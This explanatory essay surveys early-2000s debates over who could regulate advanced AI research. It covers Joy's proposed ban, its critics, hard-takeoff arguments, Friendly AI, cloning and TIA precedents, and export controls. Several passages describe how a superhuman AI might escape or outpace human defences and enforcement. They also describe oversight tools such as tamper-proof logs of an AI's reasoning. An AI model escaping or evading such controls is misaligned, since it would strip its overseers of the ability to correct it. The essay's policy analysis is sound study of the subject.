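# Who could set and enforce rules for advanced AI research in the early 2000s

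## What would authority over AI research have meant in the early 2000s?

Between 2000 and about 2009, a small number of scientists, writers and legislators argued over who could make rules for advanced AI research. Such research aimed to build machines with general abilities at or above the human level, rather than software for one task such as playing chess or reading handwriting. The argument intensified in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a prominent American computer scientist, published an essay in *Wired* on the dangers of new technologies. This was before deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, began to make rapid progress around 2012 and drew large companies into pursuing general intelligence. Nobody in the debate knew how to build such machines, and many of their colleagues doubted that anyone would build one in their lifetimes.

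Suppose that in 2003 a private group rents an office, buys some ordinary computers and sets out to build a machine more intelligent than people. Who could tell the group to stop or to follow a safety standard, and what would happen if it refused? The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that started in 2000, publicly stated its aim of building such a machine, and a handful of other small teams had similar ambitions.

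### Five parts of authority

Authority is the recognised power to make rules, check compliance and penalise violations. In practice it consists of five things, and a body can have some of them without the others.

Authority requires the power to make rules. A city council can set a speed limit because the law gives it that power, while residents who put up their own sign are only making a request. The rule-maker also needs jurisdiction over the people concerned. A French speed limit does not bind a driver in Belgium, and a medical board that disciplines doctors may have no authority over someone who sells herbal remedies.

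Another part of authority is the ability to check whether people follow the rules. A restaurant inspector can walk into the kitchen and open the fridge. A tax office compares what workers declare with what their employers report. Without independent checks like these, a rule depends on the honesty of the people it binds. The power to punish is a separate part, and it works only if the penalty threatens something the offender wants to keep. Lawyers fear disbarment, but it doesn't deter someone who never intended to practise law.

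The last part of authority is that people accept the rule-maker as legitimate. Most drivers stop at a red light on an empty road at night, even with no police in sight. During Prohibition, millions of people in the United States drank despite a constitutional amendment, federal agents and prisons.

A 2001 dispute over human cloning shows how these parts can exist separately. It resembles the AI case in that small private groups had announced an aim that alarmed other people. In March of that year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, wrote to researchers to assert its authority over attempts to clone a human being, according to its *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*. The FDA (2001) then told Congress that two existing health statutes required anyone who wanted to try to apply for permission first, and that it would refuse because it saw major unresolved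 safety questions.

Whether the existing rule covered cloning was disputed. The FDA reasoned that a cloned embryo counts as a "drug" because its purpose is to affect the body through pregnancy. Elizabeth Foley, a law professor, called that position "undefendable", according to California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*, while the FDA official who had sent the letters was "very confident" of the agency's jurisdiction. The president of the biotechnology industry's trade body sided with the FDA. His members were the companies that the agency would regulate, so the FDA's claim to authority was stronger on legitimacy than on the letter of the law.

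Checking whether researchers followed the rules was harder. ASCB (2001), the newsletter of the American Society for Cell Biology, reported that Brigitte Boisselier, scientific director of the Raelians, a religious sect, and Panos Zavos, a fertility researcher, both claimed they could clone a human. Boisselier told a congressional subcommittee that she was overseeing five scientists in the attempt. According to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, the FDA had notified her that it did not permit such experiments, and her group had filed no application. The agency sent these notices to people who had expressed an interest in cloning, so a group that kept quiet would presumably not have received one. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House committee responsible, questioned whether the FDA could regulate human cloning and promised to consider legislation.

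Cloning is also easier to monitor than programming. A cloned pregnancy needs eggs, a clinic and a woman willing to carry the child, and any of these may involve someone who reveals the project. The imaginary group of 2003 needs only computers that any office might own. Each part of authority would be hard to apply to such a group. A rule-maker would have to define what the group may not do without restricting ordinary software. Jurisdiction would have to continue if the project moved to another country. An inspector would have to read unfinished code and judge what it might become, and a penalty would have to come early enough to matter. The rule would also need legitimacy, but a researcher who thought the aim was a fantasy would have had little reason to respect a rule against it.

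### Who paid for AI research, and who aimed at general intelligence

AI research had developed with public money, most of it military. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, provided the bulk of American support for the field from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). For the first ten to fifteen years, the leading researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford could work largely without regard to immediate applications. But in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. DARPA then began to ask for interim reports and tangible results.

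In 1983 the agency announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to produce an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share spent on applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent. By the late 1990s the field's commercial successes were mostly hidden inside larger products. One was the on-screen assistant in Microsoft's Office 97, which estimated from a user's actions when they might want help. The National Research Council observed that none of these systems had demonstrated general human intelligence.

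DARPA's awards to universities for computer science fell from $207 million in 2002 to $123 million in 2004, according to agency accounts cited in IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. Including subcontracts and classified work, the total fell from $215 million to $161 million. These figures cover all of computer science, not just AI. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, denied that the agency had turned towards short-term work and said it now supported much computer science through interdisciplinary projects.

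The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, doubled its computer science budget to nearly $500 million between 1999 and 2005. But its grants were typically $150,000 or less, enough to cover a professor's summer salary and a couple of graduate students. Companies filled some of the gap. When both agencies turned down David Patterson, a Berkeley professor who wanted to use machine learning to make large computer systems more stable, he went to Google, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, which each agreed to give his laboratory $500,000 a year for five years.

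Companies also held most of the patents. By the National Research Council's count, IBM, Hitachi, Motorola, Mitsubishi and Toshiba held the most US patents related to AI between 1976 and 1997, and three of the five are Japanese. Governments in Japan and Europe ran their own research programmes, so a US rule would not have covered the whole field.

Very little of this money went to anyone trying to build a general intelligence. The founders of AI began with that goal in the 1950s, but it proved so difficult that most of the field moved to specialised programs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, complained in a 2000 interview that "only a small community" had concentrated on general intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) quote this remark to introduce their collection of papers, *Artificial general intelligence*. In its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*,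 Pennachin and Goertzel write that work on general intelligence had acquired a bad reputation, as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine.

Their survey indicates what a rule would have had to cover. The best-known project was Cyc, which had employed people since the mid-1980s to type common-sense knowledge into a computer in logical form, and had since drifted away from general intelligence towards a useful database. The other projects were much smaller: Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS, Peter Voss's neural network design, Hugo de Garis's attempt to evolve circuits and join them into a mind, and the pair's own Novamente. Most of these were at an early stage of engineering, and some existed only as designs. The pair had every reason to promote the field, but admitted that none of the projects had been "terribly successful". By 2002 DARPA had also started an effort to build a "cognitive"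 system that would reason, learn from experience and explain its own behaviour, to help or replace soldiers on dangerous duty.

Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide he has kept up to date, writes that general-purpose systems became a "less taboo" subject between roughly 2004 and 2007, though still far from a popular one. About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. They started their own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI did not share their outlook. Attendance at one workshop is a crude measure, but it suggests that a rule on advanced AI research would have applied to dozens of people in 2003.

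### Who raised the question, and in what terms

The people who worried about rules were fewer still, and most of them knew one another's work. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) got a hearing partly because Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. In the essay, he traces his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil expected machines to match and then exceed human intelligence within decades and mostly welcomed the prospect, but Joy did not. "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" he asked an audience later in 2000, in a talk described in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity would give up developing the technologies it judges too dangerous.

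SIAI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite course and proposed to build the machine safely. Its leading thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) described him on *Wired*'s news site as a 21-year-old researcher who had spent eight months on a single essay. The Foresight Institute, a think tank founded in 1986 that dealt mainly with nanotechnology, gave the subject an early public forum. In the spring of 2001, it used its news site to invite comments on a draft of Yudkowsky's essay.

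Bill Hibbard, who developed software for displaying scientific data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002 and argued with Yudkowsky over government regulation. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about dangers, including superintelligent machines, that could end or permanently cripple humanity. None of these people held public office. The subject came up at a US congressional hearing in 2003, but most of the debate took place in essays and books and on mailing lists.

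Their shared vocabulary included "singularity", a word Kurzweil did much to popularise, meaning the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and transforms society. How fast that might happen was disputed. In a hard takeoff, a machine of roughly human ability quickly improves itself to far greater intelligence. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, put the time this would take at "days or hours". Part of the reasoning is that a program able to do AI research could rewrite its own code, and the better version could then rewrite it again. It could also add more computers. Processors also run much faster than neurons. A neuron might fire 200 times a second, while a processor of the day might run at a billion cycles a second, which is five million times faster. That ratio overstates the advantage, since one processor cycle accomplishes much less than a thought, and nobody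 had observed a takeoff of any speed. But anyone who took the idea seriously had to think differently about enforcement. Fines and prison sentences work through fear of what comes afterwards, and an inspector who visited once a month could miss the whole event.

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI designed so that its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term applied to any system advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including systems far beyond human ability, so he ruled out safeguards that depend on the machine being stupid or misinformed. Because he also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, its safety had to depend on its goals.

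That definition would be hard to turn into a rule. It describes outward behaviour and leaves the internal design open, and Yudkowsky conceded that twenty futurists asked which behaviour counts as Friendly would give twenty different answers. He was more concrete about records, suggesting that a very well-funded project should keep a "flight recorder", a complete log of every input, keystroke and change to the code, on storage that could not be altered later. The programmers could then reconstruct the AI's state at any instant and confirm that nothing unrecorded had influenced it, though this would take a great deal of computing time. A project with less money could have the AI write out its train of thought in readable form, to storage that the AI could not tamper with. Yudkowsky meant these as tools for the programmers, but an outside inspector could in principle have used the same records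 if the project kept them and agreed to open them.

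## Could a ban on dangerous research have been enforced?

Joy's essay covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He worried most that the products of these fields might copy themselves, so that one robot or engineered microbe could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In the computer networks he had worked on for much of the previous 25 years, runaway copying had at worst disabled a machine or brought down a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

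Joy's fear of intelligent machines also depended on a forecast about computers. Until 1999, he had expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on a chip, to run out around 2010. Progress in building circuits from single molecules persuaded him that it would last another 30 years. He estimated that computers in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, or one doubling every 18 months. He thought this might be enough to build a robot as intelligent as a person, and that it would then be only a small step to robots that could make evolved copies of themselves.

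Nuclear weapons had been easier to control because hardly anyone could build them. At least for a time, a bomb required raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to need large operations. Governments ran most of this work in their own laboratories, so they could stop it. The new technologies were being developed by companies for profit. Joy believed that individuals or small groups would soon need only knowledge to misuse them, and knowledge is harder to restrict than raw materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

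Joy considered two alternatives before he settled on a ban. The first was a proposal by Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer and founder of the Foresight Institute, for a shield of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield could also attack living things, as an immune system does in autoimmune disease. The second was to settle other planets, but this would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. That left relinquishment, which he described as limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

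Bill Joy never listed the research that would have to stop, so someone else would have had to separate forbidden research from ordinary computing. The omission mattered most for AI, because hospitals, banks and Joy's own software also relied on the faster chips that worried him. He had helped to design three microprocessors, and wrote that he might be making tools for the technology that replaces humanity.

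### Who would have enforced Joy's ban?

Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons were very hard to develop but easy to copy, so an American programme might have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then made this kind of restraint part of international law.

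The germ weapons precedent shows that a government can shut down its own programme when it expects to be safer without it. To do so, it only has to give orders to its own employees. It would need a law to stop private companies, and the agreement of other governments to stop foreign ones. Companies also expected to make a lot of money from the technologies on Joy's list, which had not been true of germ weapons.

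Joy admitted that compliance would be difficult to verify, especially where forbidden work was hard to tell from legitimate work. Inspectors had an easier task after 1945 because civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and radioactivity is easy to measure. For the new technologies, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering the internet as well as laboratories. He did not say who would employ the inspectors, and there was little precedent to copy, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate. In *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a reviewer for the British technology news site The Register doubted that the scheme was practical.

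Companies would resist inspection because it could expose their trade secrets. Joy proposed creating new forms of intellectual property protection, though he gave no details. These might work like patents, which stop others from using a design for a number of years in return for the inventor publishing it. A company with similar protection for its unfinished research could let inspectors in without losing its product. Legislatures would have to create these rights, and courts uphold them, in every country where a competitor might copy the work. The Register's reviewer found this the more interesting proposal but took it to mean controlling dangerous technology through ownership, whereas Joy's purpose was to make companies willing to accept inspection.

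Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it. Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving physicists of the wartime atomic bomb project, had already called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. An oath could influence people inside a secret project that no inspector would find. But whistleblowers would need a body to report to, and Joy did not propose one.

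Lawsuits seemed no more promising. In a footnote, Joy cited a paper by David Forrest on strict liability, which makes developers pay for any harm they cause, even if they were not careless. No developer could pay for the destruction of all life, so under that rule nobody should, in theory, develop nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he called "not a comforting thought". He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events, and he suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up through the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. These bodies could advise governments but could not order anyone to stop their research.

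### Narrower limits and existing institutions

Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that a ban on a whole field would fail. A long trend towards smaller components was leading to nanotechnology, and many groups were working on it for different reasons, so there was no single project to cancel. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people, and deprive cancer patients of new treatments.

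He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would prohibit particular designs and leave the rest of a field alone. The Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists agree not to build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist, had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which a device has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the operators can stop the copying by turning off the server.

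Kurzweil was also more specific than Joy about who would act. Researchers would follow professional guidelines, regulators would oversee them, and the police would use computers to look for people who broke the rules. He noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words, and that Carnivore, an FBI system for reading email, had caused a public dispute. Even his narrower limits would therefore have required a good deal of surveillance.

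They also suited nanotechnology much better than AI. A nanomachine can be built without its own blueprint, but a computer program consists of instructions, and anyone who has the program can copy it. Kurzweil offered no comparable limit for intelligent machines. As evidence that society could cope, he pointed to computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. But people write viruses, and other people can study and block them. An AI more intelligent than its opponents might work out how to get past each new defence.

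Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, rejected Joy's proposal more completely. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised both medical benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way for them to stop every company and hidden group from working on AI. He argued that enforcing the ban by coercion would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

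Although More supported voluntary limits on the most dangerous designs, he expected reckless developers to ignore them. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and use them to build defences. He argued that a ban obeyed only by responsible people would be "unilateral disarmament". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God requires little and might win eternal happiness, because Joy had weighed the extinction of humanity against a supposedly small sacrifice. But More put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero and thought the sacrifice enormous, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure.

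Part of this disagreement was about values, and no inspection system could have resolved it. More added that a ban might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival.

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought it arrogant to believe that anyone could know which research to stop. In *Not By Reason Alone* (Technology Review, 2000), he gave examples of inventions whose uses their makers had not intended. In 1963, engineers let many people share one computer to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, but the real benefit was that users could share information. Radar began as a weapon of war and became essential to civil aviation. Dertouzos also saw nothing in current research that would lead to intelligent machines. He wanted to wait until the fear was based on more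 than imagination, and to stop research when danger was imminent.

That advice works for a danger that grows slowly and visibly, but it would have helped little in the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky described, which might last only days. Dertouzos did not suggest who should watch for the danger or order researchers to stop. His examples also weaken confident predictions of safety, since people who cannot foresee a technology's benefits are unlikely to foresee all its harms.

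John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked the institutions that already slow technology down. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) lists governments, courts, markets, professional networks and protest movements among them. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, but regulators, protesters, worried neighbours and treaties helped slow nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

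In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) noted that experts in 1974 had predicted about 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but the country had only around 100. They also noted that Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other crops. They considered individual scientists' refusal to take part a weak remedy for a danger as large as the one Joy described. They added that technologies this powerful might need entirely new institutions, though they also took existing ones into account.

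The cases of nuclear power and seed companies are good evidence that society can restrain an industry. A nuclear power station needs land, a licence and neighbours who tolerate it, and a seed company needs farmers and shoppers. Some of the pressure on nuclear power came only after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The private group of 2003 had no customers to boycott it and no neighbours with a reason to complain. If its first accident were the escape of a superhuman machine, the public would have no chance to respond before the next one.

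Brown and Duguid made another suggestion that would have suited AI better. They argued that any self-replicating technology depends on its physical surroundings, and that people can look there for ways to limit it. An AI needs computers and electricity, which were everywhere in 2001, so controlling them would have meant controlling ordinary life. The suggestion becomes more practical if advanced AI needs far more of both than an ordinary office can supply.

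### Would a ban have handed the lead to those who ignored it?

Yudkowsky first objected to Joy's use of the word "we". Joy wrote repeatedly that "we" must give up these technologies, as if humanity could make a decision and keep to it. Yudkowsky replied that a species united enough to do that could more easily have ended world hunger, and that at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI.

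Computers would meanwhile keep getting faster. Countries outside the agreement would become able to build AI, then smaller groups, and then "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually, he thought, it might arise by accident. A ban would therefore delay AI by a few years and ensure that the first to build it were people who had ignored the ban and who would probably care less about making it safe.

He accepted that bans could work for some other technologies. If a ban on human cloning keeps it rare, secret and expensive, opponents of cloning have achieved most of what they wanted, even if a few clinics break the law. With AI, a single violation might be enough to defeat the ban, because the first machine could transform the world.

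Yudkowsky also thought that delay would make matters worse. More computing power lets a less talented team build an AI, because the team can replace understanding with brute force, for example by having a computer generate and test vast numbers of designs. It would not make the AI similarly easier to make Friendly, since that depends on understanding what to build. Yudkowsky believed that in 2001 anyone clever enough to create an AI would probably be clever enough to make it safe. A ban that stopped the best researchers but not the chip makers would use up the time when this was still true. It would also drive projects into secrecy and stop academics from sharing ideas about safety.

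This depends on how much computing power the first advanced AI would need. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew. Suppose it needed eight times as much as a small illegal group could afford. If the power available for a given price doubled every two years, the group would catch up in six years, and a ban on larger projects would indeed have caused little delay. But if the gap were a thousandfold, catching up would take about twenty years. Governments could use that time to improve enforcement, and researchers could use it to work on safety if the ban allowed it.

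No hacker in a basement has so far built a general intelligence, and neither did any of the small projects of the early 2000s. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came mainly from large organisations that trained them on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Regulators enforcing a ban on training such systems could have inspected these data centres. They could also have limited sales of the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A limit on the largest collections of specialised chips would leave most computing alone, unlike halting Moore's law, which Yudkowsky had dismissed because it would require the whole planet to turn away from computers.

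His argument is stronger against a ban that starts late. Once a company has trained a system, someone who steals or downloads a copy can run it on far less hardware than the training required. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit that excludes small groups today may not exclude them in ten years. A rich country may also ignore the ban, and other countries would find it no easier to stop the project just because its large equipment made it easier to detect.

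Yudkowsky proposed that humanity first give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test of whether it could give up computing. Humanity has not given them up, but more than 80 years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them. A ban that fails to eliminate a technology can still keep most people from obtaining it, as long as something essential to it stays scarce. Yudkowsky later came to support an international treaty to halt advanced AI.

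### Hidden research with military uses

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, returned to Joy's proposal ten years later. By then the US military relied much more on machines. It had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that no major power would give up research with so much military value. If the United States stopped alone, hostile countries would have more reason to continue. A worldwide agreement would face the obstacles that had defeated efforts to disarm North Korea. He thought they would be greater for AI, because a nuclear bomb takes substantial infrastructure while AI research "can be done in a garage".

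McGinnis wrote that there were also many possible routes to human-level AI and that researchers would probably discover more. An inspector would not know which to watch. A government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the same research had profitable civilian uses across many industries.

McGinnis found four problems with Joy's oath. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments that needed better computers for defence would not let their scientists keep it. Industry would offer others enough money to break it. Those who wanted to comply could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI. This last problem is the most serious, since it would remain even if everyone were honest. McGinnis was somewhat unfair to call the oath Joy's principal means of enforcement, because Joy also proposed inspections.

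The hidden garage and the military laboratory also present different enforcement problems. Police would have to watch a great many private people to find a garage. An army's AI programme employs many people and is much harder to hide, but stopping it takes pressure from other states. McGinnis's argument that a ban could not work inside one country depended on the garage example, and he limited that claim to "current levels of technology".

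He wanted the US government to fund research on Friendly AI instead of imposing a ban. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, as medical researchers do for the National Institutes of Health. He thought officials knew too little to write clear safety requirements or even to define a Friendly AI. His plan would have given the government influence only over researchers who wanted its money.

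### The prohibition proposed in 2025

The idea of a ban returned with far more support on 22 October 2025, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably". The organisers at one point counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that another group, Ekō, had collected for the same petition.

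The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a prominent supporter of Donald Trump; and Prince Harry. Joy, by contrast, was a famous engineer writing largely on his own behalf in 2000. The later campaign could also cite a national poll that the institute had commissioned, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation.

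The signatories did not say who would enforce their proposal, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how public support would be measured. The definition of superintelligence also varied. The text accompanying the statement described it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release said "most", and a system could meet the press release's definition well before the other. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Such a requirement still needs someone to judge whether developers have met it and to stop those who have not.

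In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to fill this gap with the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. For projects abroad, the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls.

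Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had also resisted calls for greater oversight of the industry.

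## What powers over AI research did governments already have?

Joy's ban would have needed new laws, but governments could already interfere with computing research by cutting off a grant, refusing an export licence or ordering an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Lawmakers had created these powers for other purposes, and most applied only when someone took a particular step, such as accepting public money or shipping a computer abroad.

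### Conditions on public money

Governments' most flexible power came from paying for the research. An agency that awards a grant or contract can ask for regular reports, audits and limits on publication. If researchers break the terms, the agency can stop the payments and, in serious cases, bar them from future federal awards. DARPA, for example, could have asked every AI laboratory it funded for a safety plan.

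The European Union used this power to rule out whole subjects. Under its research programme for 2002 to 2006, it would not fund human reproductive cloning or changes to human genes that children would inherit. These exclusions applied only to the Union's own money, and each member state decided whether privately funded scientists could do the work.

Rules on experiments with people also depended mainly on funding. Since 1991, most US federal agencies had required a review board to approve studies on human subjects before they began, and the board could demand changes or suspend a study. Testing how volunteers respond to a talking computer might need approval, but writing the program would not. Privately funded work did not need approval unless it tested something like a drug or medical device, or the institution had promised to review all its research. Boards also had to ignore the possible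 long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so a board that shared Joy's fears about intelligent machines would have had to leave them out of its decision.

### How Congress ended Total Information Awareness

In September 2003, Congress used its control over spending to close Total Information Awareness (TIA), a large computing research programme. The DARPA project aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in travel bookings, purchases, emails and other records. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to Ronald Reagan, proposed it about five weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He called his presentation "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and put him in charge.

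The office ran 16 research projects, many of which overlapped with AI. Some translated foreign speech and text, while others tried to recognise people by their faces or the way they walked, or to find links between names in different documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put the office's 2003 budget at $137.5 million. Only $10 million of this was for combining the projects into a working prototype, which is why officials and critics quoted such different costs.

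Opposition grew after Poindexter described the project at a conference in August 2002. A jury had convicted him in 1990 over the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran and passed the money to rebels in Nicaragua. An appeals court later overturned the convictions, but the *New York Times* columnist William Safire reminded readers of the scandal. The office's logo, an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, also left a lasting impression, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security*.

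Some computer experts doubted that the system would work. To show why, the Congressional Research Service imagined a database of one million records, 5,000 of which belong to terrorists. Suppose the software identifies 30 per cent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 other people, so investigators would have to check 200 suspects for every terrorist they found. This was optimistic, since experts thought the real number of terrorists in the country was in the hundreds.

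In February 2003, Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that would cut off TIA's funding unless the administration produced a detailed report on the program by 20 May. The report had to assess whether the system would work and how it would affect privacy. The amendment also required specific approval from Congress before anyone deployed any part of the system, with exceptions for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence. The Pentagon then renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In late July, the *New York Times* reported that Poindexter's office was studying a futures market in which analysts would bet on likely attacks, and the Pentagon forced him to resign less than two weeks later.

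The two houses disagreed about how much of TIA to stop. The House bill limited only deployment (*Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003), while the Senate text, in a later issue of the Congressional Record, also cut off research and development. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories, also feared deployment but asked negotiators to let the research continue. Its chair, James Foley, argued that the same techniques could detect fraud or predict the failure of safety-critical parts (Harsha, *Congress Acts to Increase Science Funding, Stop TIA*, 2003). The Senate's negotiators refused, citing DARPA's mistakes, the futures market and the news that the airline JetBlue had given passenger records to a military contractor for another project.

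The final text, in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658* (2003), barred every federal department from spending money on TIA, its components or any successor. It closed Poindexter's office immediately and let DARPA keep only a few of the office's projects, which covered detecting biological attacks, wargaming, and processing foreign speech and text. The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to 0, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

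But the law made an exception for classified tools for foreign intelligence. In late 2003, a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over TIA's experimental network and renamed it. Government Executive reported that the unit dropped a project on protecting privacy and another that would have kept permanent records of misuse. The unit was already running a similar $64 million programme, which had attracted little attention. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) argued that this was because the programme had no polarising figure like Poindexter. When Wyden later asked at a hearing whether Poindexter's programmes continued elsewhere, the former NSA director Michael Hayden offered to answer only in closed session, according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*.

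Despite researchers' objections, Congress ended DARPA's programme less than a year after the first national outcry. It could name a programme and an office, so it did not have to define a dangerous kind of software. The case is much weaker evidence of Congress's power over private research, since any company could keep developing the same techniques with its own money. It also supports part of Kurzweil's warning that a broad ban would drive work underground, although here the work moved to another government agency.

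### Export controls on fast computers

Export controls applied to private companies as well as government contractors. The US Commerce Department required a licence to send the most powerful computers to certain countries, and violators could be fined or imprisoned. The rule used a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal rule applies. Officials measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

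No licence was necessary for most of the world, including Western Europe and Japan. Sales to Iran, Iraq and North Korea were essentially forbidden. For countries in between, such as China, India and Russia, the threshold rose quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give these limits for civilian buyers:

| Date of rule or announcement | Licence required above |
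|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. In December 2003, the Commerce Department removed the remaining licence requirements for machines up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for exports to countries under embargo or sanctions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

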